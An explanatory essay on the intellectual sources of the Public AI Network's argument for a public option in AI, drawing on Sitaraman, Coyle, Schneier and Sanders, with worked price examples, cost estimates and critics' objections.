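# Intellectual roots of the Public AI Network's "public option" case for AI

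## The Public AI Network and the sources it names

The Public AI Network is a coalition of researchers, advocates and technologists who want societies to provide artificial intelligence the way they provide libraries, postal services and public broadcasting. It formed in 2023, when a few companies ran nearly all the powerful AI systems open to ordinary users. The network calls its goal Public AI, meaning AI systems that are open to everyone, answerable to the public and kept as lasting public goods. Much of its case rests on an older idea from economic policy, the public option, in which a public body offers a good or service to everyone at a controlled price while private providers continue to sell theirs. With a public option for AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would stay in business and compete with a public provider, rather than being taken over by the state as they would be under nationalisation.

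These ideas predate the network. The legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman and the economist Diane Coyle had written about public options as a check on private markets, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders had called for AI that is accountable to voters. Other researchers were studying digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared systems, such as identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and companies build services. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a similar programme in 2024. The network footnotes heavily and dates its documents, so a reader can tell with fair confidence which of these people it drew on and which were working alongside it.

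### How the network formed

Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025), a retrospective from the Aspen Institute's technology programme, traces the network to conversations among three people in the summer of 2023 at DWeb Camp, the Internet Archive's gathering about the decentralised web. They were Joshua Tan of Metagov, a digital governance nonprofit; Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group; and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project. Until then, each had worked separately on a piece of what became the network. They met again later that summer to lay the groundwork for a white paper, and opened a Slack workspace in the autumn. B Cavello of Aspen Digital heard about the work as a member of Metagov's board and joined. The Rockefeller Foundation began funding Aspen Digital's part in late 2023, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation also supported it.

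By October 2025 the network had over 350 members. Aspen Digital had by then brought together more than 150 people from over 100 organisations at five in-person meetings, and it still convened the core members every week. When the network sent the US government its recommendations for a national AI action plan, Public Knowledge's *Public AI Letter on National AI Action Plan* listed participants from Public Knowledge, Metagov, Aspen Digital, Simon Fraser University, CyberKind AI and the Solarpunk AI Initiative. Public AI Inference Utility's *We build public AI* describes a sister project as a nonprofit that makes products and organises advocacy to support public model builders such as the Swiss AI Initiative and AI Singapore. Metagov is the project's fiscal sponsor, and Mozilla is one of its funders.

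### The 2023 paper

This circle's first substantial academic statement was *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023), published in November 2023, nine months before the white paper. Tan was one of its four authors, and they thanked Klein for comments on their drafts. *An Alternative to Regulation* defined public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It was chiefly concerned with foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that many applications can build on. A government might offer a public option for language models, set up a national AI agency modelled on a national health service, or support library-like organisations where people could use a range of models. The paper did not yet clearly separate these proposals from a state takeover, and it listed a *Politico* article whose headline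 called nationalisation the only way to control AI among the voices in favour of public AI.

Despite the title, Vincent and colleagues present public AI as a complement to regulation as well as an alternative. Their main argument is that a public body that builds a model gains staff and expertise it can then use to regulate others, while an agency that only writes rules for companies never gains practical experience of making and running one. They hold that this is true even if AI companies are heavily regulated as utilities, since "there is no replacement for actually building AI". The argument is plausible, but they give no example of a regulator that learned this way, and the benefit depends on people or knowledge moving from the builders to the regulators. The network's white paper later proposed a route for that, a "virtuous revolving door" through which experts from public AI institutions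 would move into regulatory agencies, the civil service and private firms.

The Public AI Network openly acknowledges the main danger to public AI, which has to be "competitive with private options, or risk irrelevance". It adds that the size of the risk depends on what else is available in a given country, and that an unpopular public model might still train officials, serve as a platform for science or help to set standards. These uses preserve the argument about learning but very little else, because a public model that hardly anyone uses puts no pressure on private prices and gives citizens no real alternative.

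*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same circle, gives a concrete example of this worry. It reports that European projects trained a series of models for particular languages, including Sweden's GPT-SW3, mostly on public computing resources. The models gained abilities in their languages, but the projects split limited computing power so finely that none had enough to build a frontier model. European efforts have since moved towards broader multilingual models.

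### The white paper's position

The Public AI Network published its white paper, *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*, on 10 August 2024. Four days later it held a launch event at the Library of Congress. According to Aspen Institute's *Building a More Public AI Ecosystem*, the event was to prepare "viable public alternatives and complements to private AI systems". The white paper names eight collaborators and notes that it does not represent the views of their institutions. Strictly speaking, "the network's position" is therefore the position of these eight people, with comments from a wider membership.

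The Public AI Network compares AI to railways, electricity and broadcasting, which gave people shared resources they could use for many purposes. It argues that AI could do the same, but that a few firms control its development. The cost of computing, data, compliance and talent keeps rivals out, and user feedback helps the leading firms improve their systems. The Network also regards large AI models as prone to natural monopoly, in which one provider can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Once customers are locked in, such a provider can raise prices and let quality slip. The Network supports this claim largely by analogy with social media, search and app stores, but the paper's own list of private foundation models (ChatGPT, Llama and Claude) shows several firms competing.

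The network argues that regulating AI companies may let societies press the brakes but "doesn't give citizens the ability to steer". It says that rules lag behind a fast-moving technology and that companies often withdraw from a regulated market when they dislike the terms. It cites Meta's refusal to release a multimodal version of its Llama model in the European Union, but one case is weak evidence that companies do this often. The network also undercuts its claim about steering when it suggests elsewhere that governments could mandate the safety standards that public builders develop, since such a mandate would be a way to steer. A narrower claim would be stronger. A regulator can forbid or require features in products that companies choose to make, but it will rarely get a company to build a model for a language or a disease that has no paying market.

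The Public AI Network then defines Public AI by three features, and insists on all of them because it expects private firms to adopt the label:

- **Public access** means that everyone can use capabilities essential to public life, free or at cost. Publishing a model's code does not achieve this. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but running a large one takes expensive hardware, and the network notes that public builders who release their models openly have watched hosting companies profit from them while they themselves depended on outside funding.
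- **Public accountability** means that the public takes part from planning to maintenance and has ultimate control. The BBC's charter is one precedent. Citizens' assemblies, data cooperatives and public regulators are among the mechanisms on offer.
- **Permanent public goods** means funding and governance that stop private owners from enclosing what the public has built. The cautionary cases are Twitter and Reddit, where users spent years building what looked like a commons before investors wanted a return.

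The white paper also sorts projects into three types using the AI stack, the layers needed to deliver AI (computing power, data, models, applications and oversight). A horizontal platform is a public option at one layer, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers shared computing power and data. A vertical platform is a complete public AI service that competes with products such as ChatGPT, much as the US Postal Service competes with private couriers. In 2024 the network could not name an existing vertical platform. It conceded that starting one might cost as much as starting a traditional utility, but expected public computing and data to lower the cost and fees to provide revenue.

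The third type, new public goods, covers tools that markets neglect, such as a medical adviser for underserved populations or a forecaster of very local weather. The network points to the standard for digital public goods, which are openly licensed software, data or models that meet published criteria, including relevance to the UN's development goals. Strictly speaking, only horizontal and vertical platforms are public options, because a new public good has no established private product to compete with. The phrase "a public option for AI" therefore covers much of the programme but not some of its most ambitious proposals.

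### A looser definition

Between November 2023 and August 2024, the test for what counts as public changed. Vincent and colleagues had tied it to public bodies. In their opening definition, public bodies fund, provide and govern the models. In a later passage, the models need only be publicly funded "and/or" provided, but public bodies must still govern them. The Public AI Network instead asks whether a system has the three features, whoever owns it. It says public ownership was the simple solution in the past but may not be feasible everywhere. It still sees states as uniquely able to make large capital investments, but it also allows for philanthropic money, public-private partnerships, and companies in which a representative deliberative body holds the decision-making power that shareholders would normally have.

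Tan and colleagues go further in the same direction. Their list of institutions accountable to the public includes universities and nonprofits as well as governments, national laboratories and public utilities. They describe public AI as closely related to DPI and make public funding a separate principle.

The Public AI Inference Utility, the sister project, is a nonprofit funded by philanthropic grants, so it falls outside the 2023 definition but could qualify under the later ones. These looser definitions let a coalition include charities, university laboratories and volunteers, and they suit countries whose citizens have reason to distrust their government. But they no longer support Vincent and colleagues' claim that public AI has an enforceable form of democratic input built in, which relied on the bodies in charge already answering to the public. A nonprofit has no electorate, so it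 must create its own means of public control. The white paper lists several without saying which would be enough.

### What the footnotes and dates show

Four works cited in the white paper's footnotes matter most for tracing its ideas. Schneier and Sanders published "Build AI by the People, for the People" in *Foreign Policy* in June 2023. Sitaraman and Anne Alstott published the book *The Public Option* in 2019, and Coyle published an essay with the same title in 2022. David Eaves, Mariana Mazzucato and Beatriz Vasconcellos published "Digital Public Infrastructure and Public Value" at University College London in March 2024.

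| Position in the white paper | Work cited |
|---|---|
| The name "Public AI" | Schneier and Sanders |
| Public options for essential capabilities | Sitaraman and Alstott |
| "Public" as advancing the common good | Eaves, Mazzucato and Vasconcellos |
| Full-service public providers | Coyle |

All four came out before the white paper, so all could have influenced it. The 2023 paper by Vincent and colleagues already cites the *Foreign Policy* essay, an April 2023 *Slate* essay by Schneier, Sanders and Henry Farrell, and a 2019 newspaper article that Sitaraman co-wrote. It uses the phrase "public option" but cites neither Sitaraman and Alstott's book nor Coyle's essay.

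Mozilla's report came out after the white paper. Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024) announced the report on 30 September 2024, seven weeks after the white paper's first release. Berkman Klein Center's *Public AI* (2024), a notice from the Harvard center, confirms that the white paper was already in circulation in August. The revised white paper of October still calls Mozilla's report "forthcoming". The two groups were nevertheless in touch, since the network thanks Nik Marda and Jasmine Sun, two of the report's three authors. It also cites an earlier Mozilla paper on trustworthy AI.

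Sitaraman's book is one of the roots of the network's case, but his centre at Vanderbilt University also works on public AI. Economic Security Project's *New Research Offers Blueprint to Build Public AI* (2024) records that the centre released new papers on the same day as Mozilla and held a joint workshop with Mozilla that week. *Public AI* (2025), a survey of the field by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, treats the network, Mozilla and the Vanderbilt centre as the sources of three separate proposals.

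A footnote in the October edition does not prove that the first edition had the same one. The October edition's version history lists only a new design and a new title for the third feature, previously "Permanently Public". Yet that edition cites a seminar from 24 September, so somebody added references after August.

A citation or an acknowledgement is evidence of contact, but it doesn't show how much a work shaped the authors' thinking. The Public AI Network thanks 35 people, among them Schneier, Sanders, Sitaraman, Coyle and Eaves, for "support, contributions, and feedback", which could mean anything from a long argument to a short email. Coyle, for example, spoke at the network's seminar in January 2024, and the white paper cites her where it introduces vertical platforms. The same passage cites Brandon Jackson's 2024 proposal for a "British AI Corporation" modelled on the BBC. Jackson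 is the first of the white paper's eight named collaborators, and Coyle may have given him the idea, or a theory to support one he already had.

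## Public options as a check on private markets: Sitaraman and Coyle

The general theory of public options comes from *The Public Option* (2019), a book by law professors Ganesh Sitaraman (Vanderbilt) and Anne Alstott (Yale). They define a public option as a government programme that provides an important service at a reasonable cost and "coexists, quite peaceably, with one or more private options" (quoted in Kahn 2026, *The Public Options Tool Kit*, a report for the Roosevelt Institute).

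The book distinguishes two types of public option. A baseline option gives everyone a minimum that they can add to privately, as retired people add their own savings to Social Security. With a competitive option, people choose between public and private providers, as they do between the US Postal Service and a private courier when they send a parcel. A public rival to ChatGPT would be a competitive option.

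In their *Introduction* to a later collection of essays, Alstott and Sitaraman give everyday American examples: public schools, swimming pools and libraries. Some of the book's other examples fit the definition badly. In *The Promise and Perils of Public Options*, a review for the free-market Manhattan Institute, Pope points out that federal law bars private companies from delivering ordinary letters. A reviewer for *Democracy Journal* thought that counting roads, canals and railways as public options stretched the term too far to be useful. These objections matter for the theory because part of the good record Sitaraman and Alstott claim for public options belongs to public monopolies.

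### The case against vouchers and regulation alone

Since the 1970s, American governments have often used vouchers or tax credits to help people buy services. Sitaraman and Alstott argue that this raises prices wherever supply cannot grow. If a city has a fixed number of homes, housing vouchers let tenants bid more for the same homes. Subsidies also create companies that depend on them and lobby to keep them. For-profit colleges are a leading example. According to Pope, their book reports that 96 percent of students at these colleges take out federally subsidised loans, compared with 48 percent at public universities. A public service is simpler, and its users know that the government provides it. Sitaraman and Alstott told Robert Kuttner of *The American Prospect* that this is why politicians find Social Security and Medicare so hard to cut.

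Public options also provide information that regulation alone does not. A regulator who wants to hold down a company's price has to know its costs, and the company has good reason to overstate them. A public provider gives everyone a figure for comparison. Economists call this yardstick competition. In *Towards Universal Coverage?*, Dixon and Holden (2019) trace the public version to Franklin Roosevelt's 1932 speech in Oregon in favour of public electric power.

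Sitaraman and Alstott recommend public options selectively. By Pope's account, they look for a good that is fundamental to equality or liberty, a market that works badly, and a service whose price, quality and availability voters can easily hold officials to account for. AI meets the last condition least clearly, because anyone can tell whether a letter arrived but a user often can't tell whether a model's answer is right.

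They also make an exception for electricity, water and sewerage, where it would be wasteful for every company to lay its own lines or pipes. They told Kuttner that in many such industries "exclusive public provision or the public-utility model might be preferable". If large AI models tend towards natural monopoly, as the Public AI Network believes, the theory it cites supports a regulated utility or a single public provider at least as much as a public option. A competitive public option makes most sense in a market that could support several sellers but has too little competition among them.

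### A worked example

In an invented example, one private firm sells access to a language model for $10 per million tokens, the short units of text that models read and write. Running the model costs the firm $2 per million tokens. A public service then opens with an equally good model and charges $3. Customers no longer have a reason to pay $10, so the firm's price falls towards $3. The firm still makes about $1 per million tokens and stays in business.

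Suppose that customers value the public service $4 less than the private one, perhaps because it is slower or makes more mistakes. The private firm can then charge up to about $7, which is the public price plus the gap in value. If the gap were more than $7, the firm could keep charging $10 and the public service would attract nobody.

Capacity matters just as much. Suppose the two services are equally good again, and that 100 customers each want a million tokens and would pay $10 for them, but the public service has computing power for only five. The private firm can keep its price at $10, sell to the other 95 and make a profit of $760. If it matched the public price and kept all 100 customers, it would make $100. Matching is more profitable only once the public service can take at least 88 of the 100. Real customers differ in what they will pay, so no real market would have a threshold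 this exact. Still, a small public service does little for people it doesn't serve.

The example also leaves out who pays. If the public service spent $5 per million tokens and charged $3, taxpayers would cover the other $2. If it charged $1, the private firm could not match that price without losing money, and customers might end up with one provider again. Dixon and Holden, who are sympathetic to the book, think it largely glosses over this problem. A public option with too little subsidy won't reach the people whom private firms neglect, but if the subsidy is too large, private firms can't compete on level terms and the public ends up paying for users who could have paid for themselves. They note that the Postal Service lost $3.9 billion in a year on revenue of $70.6 billion, even with its monopoly on letters.

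The Public AI Network makes the same argument about prices in its white paper, saying that public options act as a check on the big companies by "guaranteeing consumers will always have a low-cost, high-quality provider". That provider also has to be large, by the arithmetic above.

### Coyle and the BBC

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, wanted a public competitor in markets where price hardly matters. Facebook and Google charge their users nothing, so a rival can't put pressure on them by charging less. The Bennett School's *We need a publicly funded rival to Facebook and Google* (2018) quotes Coyle's *Financial Times* article, written a year before Sitaraman and Alstott's book. She argued that the BBC doesn't sell advertising and has to serve the people who pay its licence fee, and that its presence makes the whole British television market compete on quality. She thought a public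 digital corporation could do the same for online services.

Coyle's 2022 essay argues that tougher regulation may limit some of the harm that digital giants do, but it leaves alone the business model behind the harm, in which companies promote viral content to win attention and sell that attention to advertisers. A public competitor could make them compete over something else. Another 2022 piece by Coyle, *Does the BBC offer a model for public service digital platforms?*, suggests that funding like the BBC licence fee might make digital markets healthier too. Her argument extends the theory, since a public provider might change what private companies compete over even where it can't change their prices. It applies to AI only as far as AI companies profit from attention, because a company that sells tokens to programmers already has a reason to make its model useful to them.

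Brandon Jackson's proposal for a British AI Corporation, published by Chatham House, uses the BBC differently, focusing mainly on trust and adoption. When the BBC began in 1922, its income included a share of the price of every radio set sold, so it had to make programmes that would persuade people to buy radios. The AI corporation would have a charter committing it to fairness, honesty and creativity. It would get preferential access to public computers and about £250 million in seed funding, which would pay hundreds of experts at market rates for several years. After that, it would rely mainly on income from people using its products, and would compete with private contractors for government work.

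This plan is more concrete than most in the field, but the BBC is an imperfect precedent for it. The BBC had no domestic television rival until 1955, so its early success shows that a public monopoly can spread a new technology. But Coyle's claim about competition rests on later decades. Coyle values the licence fee because it frees the BBC from chasing revenue, whereas Jackson wants the corporation's revenue to depend on use. That would push it to build things people want, but also give it some of the incentives of the companies it is meant to improve on.

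### Sitaraman turns to AI

Sitaraman applied the idea to AI in the same year as the book. In November 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he raised the concern about concentration in a *New York Times* article with Ben Gansky and Michael Martin, "Artificial Intelligence Is Too Important to Leave to Google and Facebook Alone". Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, cite the article as an example of the case for government-run options at several layers of the AI stack, from pools of data to models.

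Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) made the fuller economic argument four years later in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, writing that parts of the AI supply chain "are already monopolistic or oligopolistic". In the version published in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) called those parts "highly concentrated", a slightly milder claim. The concentration is greatest at the bottom of the stack. *The AI Technology Stack*, a later chart by Narechania (2025), names Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as the dominant firms in making AI chips. It says the market for models "tends toward concentration", with a few firms dominating because they control training data and computing power. The white paper cites the antimonopoly article when it explains why power over AI is gathering in a few firms, so the network draws on more of Sitaraman's work than the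 book.

In this work a public option is one remedy among several. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, which presents Narechania's chart, recommends public cloud services that would set a fair baseline for prices, together with subsidies for chip factories and technical standards that make it easier to change provider. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper, go further and make regulation part of their definition of public AI. They want three kinds of rule from the American tradition of regulating utilities:

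- Structural separation would stop a company from owning two layers of the stack and using one to control the other. American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, since a railway could have charged rival mines ruinous rates.
- Nondiscrimination rules would make chip makers, cloud companies and model developers serve all customers on equal terms.
- Limits on foreign ownership would apply wherever a layer of the stack matters to national security.

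This combination gets round the problem of natural monopoly, because utility rules would cover the layers where a public competitor makes little sense.

Sitaraman and Pascal also give reasons for a public option that are unrelated to consumer prices. A government that relies on one or two suppliers can be overcharged, or refused service by an owner who dislikes its policy. They cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. If the government could do the work itself, contractors would have to offer it better terms, even if it never sold access to its system. That is a good argument for public capacity, but a system reserved for government agencies isn't a public option in the book's sense, because ordinary people can't choose it.

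They answer critics who think the state would be too slow and expensive by citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to speed up Covid vaccines. These projects show that a government can organise difficult technical work. But none of them was a public service competing with established companies for customers, and Operation Warp Speed worked largely by paying private firms.

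### What governments have built

By May 2025, Sitaraman and Parek had surveyed public AI efforts by nine governments, with separate case studies of New York and California. They found four approaches, and many countries use more than one.

| Approach | How it works | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Government obtains AI resources from private firms | NAIRR pilot, IndiaAI | Leaves government dependent on firms it may entrench |
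| Networked collaboration | Government funds universities and nonprofits | Canada's AI institutes, New York's Empire AI | Needs great scale and coordination to rival companies |
| State-corporate fusion | State invests in AI companies or owns them | China, United Arab Emirates | Makes public benefit hard to tell from private gain |
| Public options | Government funds and runs AI resources beside private ones | Japan's ABCI computing system, the Emirates' Falcon model | Needs lasting investment and skilled public staff |

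Sitaraman and Parek classify public options more strictly than the network does. The white paper counts NAIRR as a public option, while they put its pilot under outsourcing because, they say, its resources are mainly donations from companies, though they note in a footnote that private firms supplied 16 of the 36 types of resource on offer. They also leave out open-source projects without government backing, which the network's looser definition could include. By 2025 the exchange went both ways, since Sitaraman and Parek cite the white paper and thank Coyle, Schneier and Joshua Tan.

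Sitaraman and Parek conclude that public options and research networks do most to build government expertise and competition, while outsourcing is the fastest route. They infer most of this from how each approach is organised, and they don't report a case in which a public option lowered a private price. Japan's system is open to companies as well as researchers but is small compared with private computing, and AuroraGPT, a US government model for scientists, was still in training. The closest thing to a price effect came from outsourcing in India, where the government invited companies to bid to supply it with computing. The rates were below world prices, and the companies' other customers may now ask for them too, which is a kind of yardstick competition.

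### Whether the AI market needs the check

It is reasonable to suspect that AI models are a natural monopoly, because training a model is a large one-time cost that a company can spread over more customers as it grows. But this leads to a single seller only if rivals can't raise the money or reproduce the result, and so far they have done both. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that the Chinese firm DeepSeek had matched or beaten the American giants "with a fraction of the resources".

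The evidence from 2026 is stronger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell in less than 18 months from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public.

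Falling costs alone don't prove that a market is competitive. A monopolist's costs also fall when chips and methods improve, and it can pass on part of the saving while keeping a wide margin. Raschka's finding is more relevant to the white paper's premise. Any company with the hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so a closed model's owner can charge extra only for what its lead is worth to customers. In the invented example, competition from the open-weight model would already limit prices as the public service is meant to. The claim that models are a natural monopoly looks weak on this evidence.

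The argument for a public option looks stronger for chips and cloud computing, which open-weight models need as much as closed ones do. Chips are harder to target, though. Sitaraman and Parek warn that public computing projects could strengthen a dominant chip maker by buying from it. The designers of Britain's Dawn supercomputer chose Intel's processors to avoid being tied to Nvidia's proprietary software, and it isn't yet clear whether this will make the machine less competitive.

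The Public AI Network anticipated the objection about prices. In its white paper, it accepted that firms were offering affordable services "in these early days", but did not think this would protect against later lock-in. Open weights limit this danger, since nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded. But Moonshot has no duty to publish its next model, and Raschka put the best American open-weight model about six months behind the leaders. A public option could be worth having as insurance, because a government that waited for prices to rise would need years to build one. How much to spend on it depends on how likely prices are to rise, which the network does not estimate.

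Access, reliability and security would still be grounds for a public option if prices stayed low, but they don't all support the same kind of public option. Cheap AI weakens the access argument. A government could give poor people credit to spend on any model, and Sitaraman and Alstott's main objection to vouchers, that they drive up prices, is weakest where supply can expand. Public provision doesn't guarantee equal access either. Alstott and Sitaraman concede in *Challenges in Designing Equitable Public Options* that poor and rural people are often "on the losing end" of public options. The security argument supports systems that the government controls, but these need not be open to anyone else.

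Reliability is the best reason for a service open to all. A company can withdraw a model or change its terms no matter how much customers pay, and a school or small business that depends on the model can't build a replacement. Kahn counts this stability as part of access, though she also warns that a corrupt administration could exploit a public option between elections. A public body might meet much of the need by running good open-weight models at cost, without training a rival to the most advanced private ones.

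## AI that answers to voters: Schneier and Sanders

Since 2023, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders have argued in a series of essays that training an AI model involves political choices and that voters should have some control over those choices. Schneier and Sanders care most about this control. A public body that ran someone else's open-weight model at cost could give people cheap, dependable AI, but it would have no say in how the developer had trained it. One of their essays gave the network the name "Public AI".

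Schneier also belongs to the network, at least loosely. An article from the network's early days, Inside AI Policy's *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation*, calls him a contributor to the network. He told the outlet that NAIRR was "a start" towards an AI public option. *Policy 101*, a later Harvard primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, takes its definition of public AI from Sitaraman and Pascal, so his recent work draws on the economic case as well as his own.

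### From hidden choices to a public model

Schneier, Farrell and Sanders (2023), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy*, an April essay for *Slate*, began with how a company turns internet text into a chatbot. It filters the text, then pays people to try early versions and mark which answers are useful. These decisions can affect which viewpoints the chatbot favours and which controversies it avoids. Outsiders rarely learn how the company made these trade-offs and have to trust what it tells them. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues*, added that people who download Meta's Llama have no say in its development either, because Meta keeps its training data secret and decides alone how to build the next version.

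The *Slate* article proposed that the government develop a language model that everyone could use. The model would be an independent source of information and a place to test design choices that matter to democracy. Its civic uses would include helping people comment on proposed rules, explaining legislation and summarising online town meetings, and people would train it by giving feedback on those tasks. The article recommended starting with towns and states, using commercial or open-source models at first, and predicted that the hardest problems would be political.

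*Build AI by the People, for the People*, a June 2023 *Foreign Policy* essay available on Schneier on Security, sets out a national version of the public option. Schneier and Sanders asked Congress for a federal programme with its own technical experts to build models that anyone could reuse. Politicians would oversee it and could direct it to protect privacy, cut carbon emissions or stop exploiting unlicensed data.

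Suppose a company's chatbot refuses to discuss a ballot measure on rent control. Users can't tell whether the company fears controversy, wants to please an investor or made a mistake. At a hearing, a legislator could ask a public developer why its model responds as it does, and reporters could compare the two models' answers. The comparison would show that the models differ, but not which one was fairer. Customers can compare a public option's price with a private one, but there is no similar measure of fairness for political answers.

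In *Foreign Policy*, Schneier and Sanders considered and rejected two cheaper alternatives. The government could license private models, but it would have no detailed knowledge or control of the training and would still need strict regulation. It could also leave the work to nonprofits, but these depend on donors and leaders who may change their minds. Schneier and Sanders cite OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit.

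Schneier (2023) soon softened the point about nonprofits in *AI and Trust*, a talk he gave at Harvard that September. He distinguished the trust people place in friends from the trust they place in strangers. Passengers get into a stranger's taxi because laws and technology make drivers predictable. A chatbot talks like a friend, so people may trust it like one, even if its owner takes a commission from the airline it recommends. Schneier proposed transparency laws, legal duties of loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers, and public models, which he said require "political accountability, not just market accountability". Market accountability depends on customers being able to leave, whereas citizens can vote out the officials in charge of a service even when they have no alternative to it.

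He accepted universities and nonprofits as builders of public models, although voters can't remove the people who run them. Voters have only weak control even over a government model, since an election settles hundreds of issues at once and few people will base their vote on training data.

### The health-insurance comparison

In American health policy, a public option is an insurance plan that the government offers alongside private plans. The *Slate* authors expected a public model to work similarly, by widening access, showing outsiders how the industry operates and pressuring private firms on prices and features.

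In *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy*, written for the Brookings Institution, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) proposed an agency called "Centers for AI Services", modelled on the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs America's public health insurance. It would build foundation models and perhaps offer basic chatbots, while companies sold specialised products. Private contractors could supply some of the resources. This is consistent with refusing to license private models, because the agency would still decide what data to use, how to correct the model and whose interests to protect.

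The comparison with public health insurance works well for access and price, but less well for democracy. A public model would have to explain to its users what the governing party's tax bill would do, and the government responsible for the model would have an interest in the answer. A public insurance plan pays medical bills and doesn't have to answer such questions.

Sanders and colleagues also describe Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies, in which ordinary citizens advise companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic on how AI should behave. These companies are privately owned and can ignore the advice. That is a reason to want a public developer, but a public agency could also ignore the advice unless the law required otherwise.

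### What a public model costs

In *Foreign Policy*, Schneier and Sanders write that the computing for one training run of a competitive model costs $100 million or more, which a government could easily afford. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, but a rich country could still pay for it.

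But the final training run is only a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the runs that produced its released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and synthetic data. A public service would also need computers to answer its users. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The Brookings essay proposed an agency on the scale of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and an annual budget of $1.65 billion. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that budget would last about 15 days. Anthropic's figure covers the whole company, including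 its service to paying customers, and a public agency could charge fees too. Even so, the agency proposed in the Brookings essay could not keep up with the leading companies.

A developer that follows the leaders can spend much less by copying what worked. Switzerland has tried this with Apertus, a model that the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that the main run of the larger version took around 6 million hours of processor time. They estimate that a realistic run, with overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 processors, or nearly 9 million processor hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, the cost is $18 million to $27 million. ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* records a cash grant of 20 million francs to the wider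 Swiss AI Initiative for 2025 to 2028. These figures exclude the price of the supercomputer, which Switzerland already had.

The claim that a government can afford a model holds up if the model doesn't have to be among the best. In *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, from March 2026, Schneier and Sanders put Apertus a year or two behind the big companies' models and called it more than adequate for most uses. Some users agree, including the canton of Ticino, which has chosen the model to translate official documents. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports four million downloads and at least 70 outside deployments after a year.

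But Swissinfo also found that Apertus did much worse than open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. This may be because its developers trained it only on openly available data and left out websites whose owners had opted out, much as Schneier and Sanders think a public developer should.

The Zurich digital agency Liip (2026) compared Apertus 1.5, the July 2026 update, with GPT-5.6 Luna in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Luna is the smallest model in its OpenAI family. Liip's automated scoring rated 59 percent of Apertus's answers to real users as good, and 87 percent of Luna's. The gap was narrower on 20 identical questions, where Apertus scored 4.70 out of 6 and Luna 5.15. The two systems used different search software, and Luna received twice as much source text, so the difference in scores isn't entirely due to the models. Liip had limited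 the text for Apertus because its tokens cost about four times as much as Luna's.

A public model can therefore be cheap to build but expensive to use, and it will put little pressure on OpenAI if it costs more and gives worse answers. Imanol Schlag, who leads the Swiss project, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Schneier and Sanders hope its openness and respect for copyright will press companies to behave better, but they don't name a company that has changed its practices in response.

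The network is connected to this experiment through its sister project. In Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland*, the project describes itself as the official international deployer of Apertus and reports setting aside over 115,000 hours of processor time for the launch month.

### Whether to trust the government

The economist Jeremy Nighohossian, of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, attacked the whole idea in the Washington Examiner article *The government has no business in AI* (2026), a response to a similar proposal by the journalist Ezra Klein. Nighohossian expects a government model to be "obsolete before it was finished", noting that the government's health-insurance website failed at launch after years of preparation. He thinks politicians would fight over data-centre sites and load the project with conditions, as they did with subsidies for chip factories. He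 adds that the government would have to outbid the richest companies in history for engineers and chips.

Apertus suggests that "late" is a fairer word than "obsolete", but the Swiss team had a suitable computer and didn't have to set up a new agency. The Brookings paper answers the general charge by pointing to the space observatories, nuclear weapons and particle colliders that American agencies run. It admits that the Webb space telescope ran billions of dollars over budget and decades late. A late telescope can still do its job, but delay is a bigger problem for language models because few people would want one from ten years ago.

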